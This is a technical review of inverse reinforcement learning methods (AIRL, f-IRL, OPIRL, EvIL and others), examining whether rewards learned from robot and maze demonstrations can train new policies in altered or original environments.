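*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that AIRL does imitate well with SAC if the policy is updated several times after each discriminator update. The failures may depend on implementation details. Arnob's result is harder to explain this way, since his co-trained policy did learn to run on the healthy ant.

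### How the newer methods compare with their oracles

The f-IRL method adjusts a state-only reward until a policy trained on it visits each state about as often as the expert did. Ni and colleagues compared it with maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL) in the disabled-ant test. MaxEnt IRL is an older method that raises the reward for states the expert visits more often than the current policy does and lowers it for the others.

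Hoshino and colleagues' method, OPIRL, keeps AIRL's discriminator but reuses older samples more extensively than Fu and colleagues did. It trains the discriminator to distinguish the expert's steps from a store of the agent's past experience. OPIRL also pulls the policy towards the expert's action whenever its value estimates favour that action. For the transfer tests, Hoshino and colleagues stopped learning the reward after 500,000 steps, half as many as in their imitation tests, to avoid fitting it too closely to the current policy. They write the reward as a function of state and action, as in EAIRL.

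The table collects the results from 2018 to 2021. The last column gives each ant score as a percentage of the oracle's score in the same paper. Maze returns are negative, which makes percentages meaningless, so for the mazes the column gives the difference from the oracle's score in points.

| Tested by | Target | Learned reward | Mean score | Oracle | Compared with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
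| Qureshi and colleagues | Ant, front legs disabled | EAIRL | 348.4 | 432.7 | 81% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Ant, front legs disabled | AIRL, state-only | 175.5 | 432.7 | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Ant, front legs disabled | AIRL, state-action | 46.1 | 432.7 | 11% |
| *f-IRL* | Ant, front legs disabled | MaxEnt IRL | 145.5 | 315.5 | 46% |
| *f-IRL* | Ant, front legs disabled | f-IRL | 141.1 | 315.5 | 45% |
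| Hoshino and colleagues | Ant, front legs shortened | OPIRL | 621.9 | 729.9 | 85% |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Ant, front legs shortened | f-IRL | 463.1 | 729.9 | 63% |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Ant, front legs shortened | AIRL | −9.1 | 729.9 | Below zero |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Ant, all legs doubled | OPIRL | 2024.1 | 5419.4 | 37% |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Ant, all legs doubled | f-IRL | 554.4 | 5419.4 | 10% |
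| Hoshino and colleagues | Ant, all legs doubled | AIRL | −42.8 | 5419.4 | Below zero |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Maze, wall moved | EAIRL | −7.01 | −4.98 | 2.03 lower |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Maze, wall moved | AIRL, state-only | −8.07 | −4.98 | 3.09 lower |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Maze, wall moved | AIRL, state-action | −19.28 | −4.98 | 14.30 lower |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Maze, wall moved | OPIRL | −14.4 | −8.4 | 6.0 lower |
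| Hoshino and colleagues | Maze, wall moved | AIRL | −44.4 | −8.4 | 36.0 lower |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Maze, wall moved | f-IRL | −120.0 | −8.4 | 111.6 lower |

Qureshi and colleagues averaged over five seeds, as did Hoshino and colleagues. Ni and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used for their ant scores. In their main text, f-IRL scores slightly below MaxEnt IRL, but in an appendix they report an f-IRL score of 232.5, which would be 74% of the oracle, and say it beats the baselines by a large margin. That score comes from the best single seed, with up to 50 demonstrations, and they compare it with unchanged scores for the other methods. They also say in one place that the main result used 16 demonstrations and in another that it used 32.

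Hoshino and colleagues ran the original f-IRL implementation with its original settings, and new policies trained on the learned reward reached 63% of the study's oracle performance on the ant with shortened legs. This is the clearest case so far of a reward-learning method transferring to a damaged ant in a test by a different group.

### Why the raw scores are not comparable

All four groups describe an ant with two crippled front legs that has to run forwards, but their oracles scored 315.5, 432.7, 729.9 and, in Arnob's study, 1089. A score of 300 would be close to the oracle's score in one paper and less than a third of the oracle's score in another.

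Some of the difference in oracle scores comes from the training algorithm. The two lowest scores come from TRPO, while Arnob's comes from SAC, which Hoshino and colleagues also used to train their experts. The ants also differ. In Fu and colleagues' version, which Arnob and Ni and colleagues reused, the motors in the disabled joints produce about 150 times less torque than those in the healthy joints for the same command. Hoshino and colleagues describe theirs as a standard benchmark ant modified to have shorter front legs. A longer time limit or a small change to the reward formula would also shift every score.

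The mazes look more alike, but the original task had a fixed goal, whereas Hoshino and colleagues gave the learner 16 demonstrations to cover a variety of goal positions. A reward that has to work for several goals is harder to learn, which may partly explain why OPIRL finished further from its oracle than AIRL had in 2017.

Dividing each score by the oracle's score removes some of these differences. AIRL's raw score on the ant was 130.3 in 2017 and 175.5 in the later study, but both come to 41% of the oracle's score. The division helps only if the oracle had the same training as the policies under test. Ni and colleagues trained their policies with SAC, but the "ground-truth" score in their table is 315.5, identical to that of Fu and colleagues' TRPO oracle. Their score of 141.1 is 45% of that figure, but it would be only 13% of the 1089 that Arnob's SAC oracle scored on the same ant. The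 training settings differed, so the 13% is not a correction, but it shows how much the reported 45% depends on using Fu and colleagues' oracle.

In the maze, the best transferred imitation policy in Hoshino and colleagues' study scored −32.1. Taking that as a lower reference point, OPIRL's score of −14.4 closes about 75% of the gap to the oracle, which fits their statement that OPIRL was the only method to solve the task.

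### Longer legs and more walls

Hoshino and colleagues also doubled the length of the ant's four legs. OPIRL reached only 37% of the oracle's score on this larger ant, with a mean of 2024.1 and a standard deviation of 1434.5, compared with 85% on the ant with shortened legs. The larger ant looks like the easier change, since it runs in the same manner as the original, while the one with shortened legs has to turn around first. Imitation policies copied from the source failed on both. Hoshino and colleagues describe OPIRL as near-optimal on these ants, which is fair for the shortened legs but not for the long ones.

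One possible explanation is that a larger, faster ant enters states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the reward has to extrapolate. Another is that the reward was only roughly right from the start and the long legs increased the effect of its errors. Training a new policy on the healthy ant would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report this test.

OPIRL came first on all three targets, but the order of the other methods changed. The f-IRL reward was second on both ants but last in the maze, where it scored −120.0, far below AIRL's −44.4 and below every policy copied from the source. Ni and colleagues extend Fu and colleagues' recovery proof to their own method, but the maze score shows that such a proof guarantees little once the reward is a neural network fitted to limited data. Success on the ant also poorly predicts success in the maze, even when the same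 team runs the same algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues created two new tests of reward transfer by adding walls to the maze. In one, the algorithm learns a reward in a maze with one wall, and a new policy is then trained on that reward in a maze with several walls. In the other, the first maze has two walls instead of one. Both are harder tests of the reward than the original task, because a longer detour can take the agent through places that the expert had no reason to visit.

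### Does the algorithm used in the source decide whether the reward transfers?

Zhang and colleagues think the failures of AIRL with SAC have a common cause. According to the paper, AIRL with SAC imitates the expert better in the source environment but learns a worse reward. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method related to TRPO, and then training the new policy in the target environment with SAC.

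Their argument starts from a learned reward r′ that leads to the same best policy as the true reward r, both of them state-only. They assume that the values of the actions under the two rewards then differ only by some function f of the state. Writing out the values for both rewards and subtracting gives

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s),

where E is the average over next states. If the states are linked closely enough, f must be constant, which is Fu and colleagues' result. SAC's values also include its bonus for varied choices, which has a weight α. With SAC, the subtraction leaves an extra term,

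γαE[log π(a′|s′)],

where π is the best policy in the source and a′ is its next action. That policy depends on the source dynamics, so the reward does too, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL with SAC cannot separate the two.

The extra term appears because the proof includes the bonus in the learner's values but not in the expert's. If both include it with the same weight, the two terms cancel. Arnob, Ni and colleagues, and Hoshino and colleagues all took their demonstrations from SAC experts, which are trained with the bonus, so the proof does not apply to the failures it is meant to explain. The term also disappears for an expert that earns no bonus if it always takes one best action, because that action has probability 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

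AIRL's usual training reward includes an entropy bonus, −log π(a|s), whichever algorithm trains the policy, so using PPO does not remove it. SAC adds its own entropy bonus, so combining it with AIRL can count the bonus twice. Arnob removed the term from AIRL's reward, leaving only SAC's bonus, and still could not train the disabled ant.

The other 2024 paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shares two authors with the first and recommends the same combination for a different reason. It first defends AIRL itself, replacing the condition on links between states with one on P, the matrix of transition probabilities under the best policy. The authors argue that AIRL can recover the reward up to a constant as the discount approaches 1 if P minus the identity matrix has a rank one below the number of states. This condition fails when an agent can get permanently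 stuck in either of two separate parts of the environment.

Nobody can observe P in a realistic task, so the authors treat it as random and show that a large random matrix of this kind almost always meets the condition. They infer that poor transfer must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm. But a flat random matrix lets the agent jump from any state to any other in one step, while an ant or a point in a maze can reach only nearby states. The authors extend the result to cases with some prior knowledge, such as the location of obstacles. Even if this rules out one flaw in AIRL's theory, poor transfer could still have causes other than the training algorithm, such as too few demonstrations. The proof also requires the learned and true values to differ by the same amount for every action in a state. As the two-route example showed, a learned reward can lead to the right behaviour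 in the source without meeting that requirement.

They argue against using SAC in the source environment because it learns from data that older policies collected. Correcting for this normally means weighting each action by the current policy's probability of taking it divided by the old policy's, and these weights can vary wildly. This is a real problem for some off-policy algorithms, but the SAC update that Arnob sets out has no such weights, so if stored data harm the reward, they must do so in another way.

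Off-policy training in the source did not ruin every reward in the table. OPIRL learns its reward entirely from stored experience, and f-IRL trains its policy with SAC, yet new policies trained on their rewards reached 85% and 63% of the oracle on the ant with shortened legs. The evidence that off-policy training harms transfer is stronger for AIRL, whose reward transferred in both studies that used TRPO and failed on the ant in all three that used SAC. But those studies also differed in their code, tuning and training time, and Arnob did not start with a fresh policy.

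Both 2024 papers report that learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC improves transfer. An improvement over the original AIRL scores could come from SAC alone, because a stronger algorithm in the target can score higher with the same reward. The difference between the TRPO and SAC oracles on the disabled ant suggests that this effect could be large. To isolate the effect of the source algorithm, experimenters would have to learn one AIRL reward with PPO and another with SAC from the same demonstrations, then train new policies on both with SAC in the target.

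## Does a learned reward still work when a new policy is trained in the original environment?

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained new policies in the maze where AIRL had learned its reward, a test that Fu and colleagues did not report, and the reward failed. The policy trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the frozen reward scored −27.3.

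The task was the 2017 maze, first with the wall in its original position and then with the wall moved. The table gives mean returns under the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better. Each score for fresh policies is the average of nine training runs.

| Reward | Co-trained policy, original maze | Fresh policies, original maze | Fresh policies, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
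| Fitted to reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Deliberately misleading reward | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Gleave and colleagues wrote the misleading reward by hand. It equals the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on AIRL's state-action reward did about as badly as policies trained on the misleading reward, although the policy co-trained with that AIRL reward had the best score in the table's first column.

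New policies trained on the state-only reward scored −22.7 in the altered maze, 16.1 points below the oracle. In the original maze, they scored 22.1 points below it. Since the gap was larger without the moved wall, the wall can't be the main cause of the low score, though a test in the altered maze alone would have suggested it was.

Bad luck in training the new policies is also an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence interval for the state-only reward in the original environment is so narrow that both ends round to −27.3. However, all nine training runs used the same learned reward. AIRL's results varied a lot between runs, so Gleave and colleagues ran it five times and kept the run with the highest true return, which they describe as a bias in AIRL's favour. That return was probably the co-trained policy's. If so, the selection favoured good imitation and not necessarily a reward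 that trains new policies well. The other four rewards might have done better or worse.

The rewards fitted to labels and to preferences worked in both mazes. They were easier to learn because the training data included either the true reward's values or choices between pairs of short runs based on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues also tuned these methods and trained them for 5 to 10 million steps, compared with 1 million for AIRL. These results therefore don't show that demonstrations are a worse source of rewards. But all three methods used reward networks of the same size, so a network of that size can represent a reward that trains new policies in this maze.

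### Why the published maze result was better

In 2017, new policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored within 0.37 points of the oracle in the altered maze. Qureshi and colleagues later found a gap of 3.09, and Gleave and colleagues found a gap of 16.1 on nominally the same test. Gleave and colleagues used a separate open-source implementation with near-default settings, which differed from the original in several ways.

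One difference between the studies is that Fu and colleagues used a linear reward term, while Gleave and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers. A linear function of the agent's position changes at the same rate across the whole maze, including places the expert never visited, whereas a network can take almost any value in those places. The linear form may explain much of the original result, though neither study tested this.

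Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds, but the settings that Gleave and colleagues list don't include a store of past samples.

Fu and colleagues also trained policies with a different algorithm, TRPO, while Gleave and colleagues used PPO both to learn the reward and to train the new policies. Zhang and colleagues later recommended learning the reward with PPO instead of SAC, but Gleave and colleagues had already used PPO, so that choice alone is not enough to ensure that a learned reward works for a new policy.

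Gleave and colleagues did not vary these choices one at a time because they were testing a way of comparing rewards, not AIRL itself. In this one case, AIRL imitated an expert almost perfectly but produced a reward that could not train a new policy. The published successes are still evidence that AIRL can produce a usable maze reward, at least with the original code.

### A reward that stops changing

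In the same year, Ni and colleagues explicitly aimed to learn a reward that could be used to retrain a policy in the original environment. They distinguish the shifting reward in adversarial imitation from what they call a stationary reward, a fixed function that leads a policy to behave like the expert when it is trained from scratch until it stops improving. *f-IRL* learns this reward by comparing how often the expert and the policy visit each state.

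Let ρ_E(s) be the expert's share of visits to state s and ρ(s) the policy's. A mathematical measure of the difference between these two distributions serves as the loss L. Ni and colleagues derive how L changes with the parameters of the reward r:

∇L = (1/αT) × cov( Σ h(ρ_E(s)/ρ(s)), Σ ∇r(s) ).

Both sums are over the T states in a run, and the covariance is taken across runs of the current policy. α weights the bonus for varied choices, and h is a decreasing function that depends on the chosen measure of difference. For one common measure, h(u) = −u.

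Suppose the expert spends 10% of its time in some region and the policy only 2%. The ratio of expert to policy time there is 5, so runs that pass through the region have a high total ratio, and the update raises the reward for states typical of such runs. To estimate the ratio, f-IRL trains a discriminator D and computes D/(1 − D). In this example D is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or about 0.83, which again gives a ratio of 5. The method still uses a discriminator, but the reward is a separate network.

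The separation matters once the policy matches the expert. The ratio is then 1 in every state, so the first sum is the same for every run. The covariance of a constant with anything is zero, so the reward keeps its current values. GAIL has no separate reward network, so in theory its reward goes flat at this point.

This derivation assumes that the policy is optimal for the current reward at each update, which a practical algorithm only approximates. For high-dimensional tasks, Ni and colleagues also mixed the expert's runs with the policy's in the update, because learning was slow with the exact version. So they still had to test whether the final reward could train a new policy.

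Each algorithm learned a reward from a single expert run on each of four simulated robots. The reward was then frozen, and a new policy was trained on it with SAC until it converged. The table shows the new policy's return as a share of the expert's. The f-IRL scores are averages over three versions that use different divergence measures.

| Robot | MaxEnt IRL, co-trained | MaxEnt IRL, fresh | f-IRL, co-trained | f-IRL, fresh | AIRL, co-trained | AIRL, fresh |
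|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.01 | Not tested |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| Half-cheetah | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.00 | Not tested |

Newly trained policies did about as well as the co-trained ones or better. The largest gain was on the ant, where policies trained on the MaxEnt IRL reward reached 79% of the expert's return, compared with 54% for the co-trained policy. The co-trained policy's return therefore understated how good that reward was. MaxEnt IRL is also older than f-IRL, so success in the original environment does not depend on f-IRL's particular formula.

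The AIRL result is much less informative, because this version of AIRL had already failed at imitation. Ni and colleagues retrained on its reward only for the half-cheetah, the task on which it did best.

Ni and colleagues state flatly that rewards from adversarial imitation can't train a new policy from scratch. But they did not train new policies on the discriminators from GAIL or f-MAX, a related imitation method, for any of these robots.

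### The same test for adversarial imitation

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, ran the missing test and found that the learned rewards failed when a new policy was trained in the original environment. They trained experts with PPO for 50 million steps on the hopper, walker and ant, and recorded 100 runs of each. Some of their results also cover a simulated humanoid. Their imitation algorithm was based on GAIL and added a penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output and a decaying learning rate to stabilize training. The discriminators took only states as input, and PPO trained the policies.

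On the ant, policies trained from scratch on the final reward ended with negative returns. On the hopper, walker and humanoid, they improved at first, then levelled off below the expert. Sapora and colleagues suggest that these policies may be stuck, in which case longer training would not help. They report learning curves over five seeds but no final scores, so the exact share of the expert's return that the policies reached is unclear.

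A shortage of demonstrations is an unlikely cause. In the f-IRL experiments, rewards learned from a single demonstration run were enough to train good policies for the hopper, walker and ant, while here 100 runs were not enough. The scores are not comparable, because the two groups used different training algorithms and software.

Sapora and colleagues point instead to how often the algorithm trains a policy to completion. Many older IRL methods train one fully after every change to the reward, so their final reward has already been used to train a policy. GAIL and AIRL save time by improving the policy only slightly between changes, so they never test whether any single version of the reward could train a policy from scratch.

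### Repairing the reward

Retraining to completion at every step would be too slow for these robots, so Sapora and colleagues looked for changes that required less computation. They call the repaired algorithm IRL++.

Their first change was to train the discriminator on runs from all past policies. The loss compares the average reward on the learner's runs with the average on the expert's. If the algorithm uses only recent runs and the learner matches the expert, the two averages are equal for any reward function, so the comparison no longer constrains the reward. Including runs from earlier, less skilled policies means the reward must still distinguish the expert from a beginner. Fu and colleagues applied the same idea on a smaller scale by storing runs from 20 rounds.

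IRL++ also trains five policies and five discriminators in parallel. Each discriminator learns from a different policy's runs, and the reward is the average of all five. A single discriminator might give a high value to a state that its policy has never visited, but the others are less likely to make the same mistake.

Finally, the algorithm occasionally replaces a policy with a randomly initialised one. The probability of a reset falls steadily during training. Each reset exposes the discriminators to the kind of behaviour a fresh policy will show later.

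Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the ant task to see which changes mattered. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear match.

| Version | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All repairs except the store of old runs | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| All repairs except the penalty on large weights | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
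| All repairs, larger reward network | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Unrepaired | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Unrepaired, plus resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Unrepaired, plus the store of old runs | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Unrepaired, plus the penalty on large weights | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Unrepaired, larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Resets made the biggest difference. With five policies, adding only resets raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.63, almost as high as with all the repairs together. A larger reward network worsened the results, so the original network was probably not too small for the task. The penalty on large weights helped slightly here, but the published settings list its strength as zero, and it is unclear whether the main experiments used it.

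The correlations are only indirect evidence of whether retraining would work. Sapora and colleagues computed them on states that the learner had visited, and a new policy may visit others. A low correlation can also be harmless if it comes from potential-based shaping.

The learning curves give more direct evidence. Given enough time, new policies trained on the IRL++ reward did far better than those trained on the unrepaired reward, but they learned slowly on the walker and the ant.

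### Evolving a shaping term

The complete method, EvIL, adds a potential shaping term to speed up retraining. In theory, the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, as in the two-route example, because an agent can then act well by looking only one step ahead. Nobody knows these values for a simulated robot. Training an expert produces an estimate of them, but the estimate is likely to be accurate only in states the expert visits, and an agent starting to learn spends its time in others. When Sapora and colleagues used this estimate as the potential, it slowed learning on the hopper, walker and humanoid and helped only on the ant.

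They therefore searched for a potential directly, using an evolution strategy. The search starts with a random network for the potential. In each iteration, it makes 64 randomly altered copies of the network, trains a new policy with each copy's shaping added to the frozen reward, and measures the area under each learning curve. It then shifts the network's parameters towards the copies that led to faster learning. Both training and measurement use the learned reward because the true one is hidden.

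The search ran for 300 cycles, or 19,200 partial training runs for a single shaping term. For the hopper and walker, each run covered the first 20% of normal training. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that the search would usually use more resources than it saves if every run took place on real hardware. They recommend the method when the search can run in a simulator and the final retraining happens in an environment that takes more resources to run.

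With the evolved shaping, fresh policies matched or exceeded the expert on the hopper and humanoid. On the ant, they scored thousands of points more than without it. Since shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, it must have improved on IRL++ by making training easier. Evidently, a frozen reward can be hard to train on even if its optimal policy is good.

### Transfer with a repaired reward

Sapora and colleagues then retrained policies in two kinds of altered environment that the reward learner had no access to. In the first, the robot took a random action 5% of the time instead of the one its policy chose. In the second, they randomly changed the robot's body and joint ranges and tested ten variants of each robot.

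EvIL did best in both tests, followed by IRL++ and then behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state and runs that policy unchanged in the target environment. It did noticeably worse in the test with altered bodies than in the one with random actions. The shaping term evolved in the old environment still sped up learning in the new ones.

Some of the changes to the body were modest. The length settings for the hopper's foot, leg and thigh varied by about a tenth around their midpoints. The size setting for the ant's leg segments varied more, from 0.05 to 0.11, but the ant kept all four working legs. Unlike the disabled ant of 2017, an altered hopper or ant could probably use something close to its old gait.

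Judging by the captions, the transfer figures compare EvIL only with behavioural cloning and IRL++, not with an oracle. They also leave out the unrepaired reward, so they can't show whether the repairs that helped in the original environment also improved transfer.

The third omission is a comparison with the policy trained alongside the reward. Unlike a behaviourally cloned policy, that policy was trained by interacting with the environment, so it might have still worked after small changes without retraining. The results support the claim that EvIL's rewards transfer better than a cloned policy, but they don't show that retraining was necessary.

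### Learning a reward without a discriminator

Other groups have tried to get a reusable reward by changing what the learning algorithm optimises. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that methods based on maximum entropy (MaxEnt) IRL, in which they include AIRL and f-IRL, give high rewards near the demonstrations but little guidance elsewhere. In their example, a point agent has to reach the centre of a square, given four demonstrations. The MaxEnt reward is high along the four demonstrated paths, but it doesn't guide an agent that starts somewhere else towards the centre.

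This criticism is compatible with the good scores for MaxEnt IRL and f-IRL on the four robots, because those experiments retrained policies on the same task as the demonstrations. Szot and colleagues were interested in new starting points and goals, which require the reward to be useful over a wider range of states even though the dynamics stay the same.

BC-IRL changes the reward according to its effect on a policy. In each round:

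1. PPO updates the policy on the current reward, using runs that the policy has just made.
2. The algorithm measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states.
3. It traces this error back through the policy update to the reward's parameters and adjusts them so that the same update would have brought the policy closer to the expert.

The last step requires a policy update that depends directly on the reward. SAC is unsuitable because it updates the policy through a separate value estimate. The learned reward depends only on the state.

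Szot and colleagues report more than twice the success rate of earlier methods in difficult new settings on two robotic control tasks. They attribute this to exploration, because the policy visits many states outside the demonstrations while it is learning, and the reward has to be useful there too. But each change to the reward depends only on a few updates to the current policy. The method does not include a test of whether the final reward could train a random policy to the expert's level, so the claim that it can depends on the experiments.

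A reward can also come from comparing two models of behaviour, without training a policy. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) use two diffusion models, which generate a sequence of states and actions by gradually removing noise from a random one. They trained the base model on exploratory runs through a two-dimensional maze and the expert model on runs that headed for a goal.

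At each step of the process, each model outputs a change that would make a noisy sequence more like its training data. Nuti and colleagues train a reward network so that its gradient, the direction in which the reward rises fastest, matches the difference between the two models' outputs. Adding this gradient to the base model's output turns exploratory behaviour into expert behaviour. They prove that under idealised conditions exactly one such reward exists, apart from an added constant.

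In the mazes, the extracted reward peaked at the goal in various layouts, and fresh policies trained on it reportedly reached about 74% of the score of policies trained on the true reward. This is clear evidence that a learned reward can train new policies, but the method had an advantage over AIRL because its exploratory runs gave it data from parts of the maze an expert would never visit. Nuti and colleagues also tested the hopper, half-cheetah and walker, but there used the reward to steer the existing base model, which is easier than training a policy from scratch.

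*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) fits a diffusion policy to the demonstrations and recovers a reward from it without further interaction with the environment. It trains each component once, so the policy and reward don't adapt to each other. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) includes both reward recovery and imitation among its main measures. It covers nine simulated tasks and uses the same locomotion demonstrations as f-IRL.

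### Were these discriminators ever meant for reuse?

GAIL's discriminator was only ever a tool for training one policy, as Ni and colleagues pointed out in 2020. The failures in the EvIL experiments are therefore unsurprising for GAIL, and arguably are not evidence about algorithms designed to recover a reward. In a small experiment, Ni and colleagues also found that GAIL's discriminator was a poor substitute for a reward. The target behaviour was to visit every part of a square room equally often. The rewards from f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL rose with distance from the starting corner, which draws the agent to places it would otherwise seldom reach. The discriminators from GAIL and f-MAX had a different pattern, which would not lead to even visits.

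The objection does not apply to AIRL, which Fu and colleagues designed to yield a reusable reward. But the half-cheetah failure is weak evidence against AIRL, because AIRL had not learned to imitate in that environment. The evidence that its rewards fail in the original environment therefore comes mainly from the experiment by Gleave and colleagues, which used one maze, one learned reward for each version of AIRL, and one implementation.

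In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells about 7 km wide and represented each route as a series of moves between neighbouring cells. They then froze each reward and used PPO to train a new agent on it. The map stayed the same, but the destinations came from voyages by ships excluded from the reward-learning data.

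The main version of AIRL in the ship study omits the split between reward and shaping and uses the discriminator's raw output as the reward. New agents trained on this reward reached their destinations in 59.1% of attempts, averaged over three seeds, which suggests that the raw output can be useful for retraining. Agents trained on the reward from PEMIRL, which extends AIRL with an estimate of each ship's individual habits, succeeded in 59.2% of attempts, and GAIL's discriminator led to a similar result. The policy trained alongside the PEMIRL reward succeeded in only 4.2%, so the retrained agents did better than the original policy, the reverse of the maze result.

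The true reward of an Arctic ship captain is unknown, so Vaidheeswaran and colleagues evaluated the learned rewards by counting arrivals, which is a lenient standard for navigating through ice. Complete routes generated from the AIRL and PEMIRL models were 12 to 14 times as long as the real ones. A simpler linear reward produced the most realistic routes, at 0.77 times the real length, but was the worst of the three for training new agents.

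## Why can the policy trained alongside a reward succeed where a new one fails?

The co-trained policy learns from a long series of rewards, whereas a new policy must get from random behaviour to the expert's using only the final one. Researchers have proposed four reasons why the final reward may not be enough: the final discriminator no longer provides the guidance it gave earlier in training, the data cover too little behaviour, the reward is spuriously high where there are no data, or the reward is correct but too hard to optimise.

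There is direct evidence that difficult optimisation is part of the problem for rewards learned from demonstrations. The clearest experiments on coverage and spurious rewards come from preference learning, which fits a reward to choices between pairs of short runs.

### The discriminator is a moving target

A discriminator compares the expert with the current policy, so its output changes whenever the policy does. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which used GAIL to train agents that take in images and text, identifies this as the main difference between GAIL and traditional IRL.

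Suppose the expert spends 10% of its time near the start and 90% near the goal, while an untrained policy does the reverse. The best discriminator outputs 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 near the start and 0.9 near the goal, which pushes the policy towards the goal. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 in both places, which *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) describes as the end point for GAIL. A new policy spends most of its time near the start, and this final discriminator doesn't push it towards the goal because its output is the same in both places.

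AIRL's learned function does not go flat in this way. But as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, it is guaranteed to preserve the expert's preferences only for states and actions that both the expert and the policy visit, and only if the policy has fully matched the expert. If it hasn't, the discriminator's output reflects the current policy rather than the expert. Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is accurate for the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with.

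*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) illustrates the drift in an L-shaped maze. The paper compares the discriminator from adversarial motion priors (AMP), an imitation method for animated characters, with an energy function, a reward learned in advance from the expert's data alone. For one fixed position, it plots the reward for each possible next position at several stages of training. The energy function stayed the same, while the discriminator kept lowering its output wherever the current policy went.

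A reward that changes during training does not necessarily harm imitation. The same paper trained a simulated character with both AMP and NEAR, five times per task. The average pose error for a crane pose was 0.82 metres with AMP and 0.94 with NEAR. For walking, both methods averaged 0.51. The paper did not train a new policy on a frozen AMP discriminator, so the maze plot shows that the reward changes, but not that this makes retraining fail.

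NEAR shows that a reward fitted beforehand to demonstrations can train a new policy. However, its training runs started from poses in the expert's recordings, so the policy did not have to reach them on its own. The method also switches between smoother and sharper versions of the energy function during training. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes another fixed reward, based on how accurately a frozen diffusion model removes noise added to the policy's actions. Training combines this reward with a separate task reward, so a good policy would not show that the learned reward is sufficient alone.

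### Small updates or full training

Whether a reward that changes during training ends up useful depends partly on how much the policy trains between changes. Sapora and colleagues describe IRL as a game over the expert's return minus the policy's return, both measured under the learned reward. Changes to the reward increase this difference, and changes to the policy reduce it.

Older IRL methods train the policy to completion after every change to the reward. If the best policy for the new reward behaves badly, this shows up in the same round, and the algorithm can correct the reward in the next.

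GAIL and AIRL alternate small steps without this check. According to their published settings, Sapora and colleagues ran 2,441 rounds with one gradient update in each inner loop. The final policy was therefore trained on thousands of slightly different rewards, and the last reward may have a very different optimal policy. The usual game-theoretic guarantee for small alternating steps applies to the average over all rounds and implies little about the last reward alone.

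Sapora and colleagues found that storing old runs and occasionally resetting the policy both brought the learned reward closer to the true one, which fits this explanation. But both repairs also expose the discriminator to a wider range of behaviour, so they would also help if the real problem were narrow coverage, and the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The data cover too little behaviour

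Preference learning has no discriminator, and its stored comparisons remain valid when the policy changes. If new policies trained on rewards learned from preferences still fail, a discriminator that changes during training cannot be the only cause.

McKinney and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah in 2023. In each of 50 rounds, they collected short segments of behaviour from the co-trained policy, and a program compared pairs of segments using the true reward, with some randomness. They then updated the learned reward and trained the policy further with SAC. Each run used 2,000 comparisons in total.

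In one experiment, researchers varied the co-trained policy's training from 1 million to 8 million total environment steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five fresh policies on each frozen reward, for a total of 50 fresh policies per setting. With more steps, the co-trained policies got better and the fresh policies got worse, so choosing a setting by the co-trained policy's score would have selected the worst reward for retraining.

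McKinney and colleagues examined example datasets from the two extremes. With 8 million steps, most segments came from behaviour with a high true reward, while with 1 million the segments were spread more evenly between poor and good behaviour. They suggest that a reward network trained mainly on good behaviour, with few examples of the transition from bad to good, overfits and so gives poor guidance to a random policy.

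This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed coverage only indirectly, through longer training, which also changes the policy in other ways. For instance, the policy has more time to exploit mistakes in each version of the reward. A more direct test would keep the policy's training fixed and fit rewards to different selections of its segments. Task complexity is unlikely to explain the failures, because the half-cheetah's true reward is essentially a linear function of the network's inputs.

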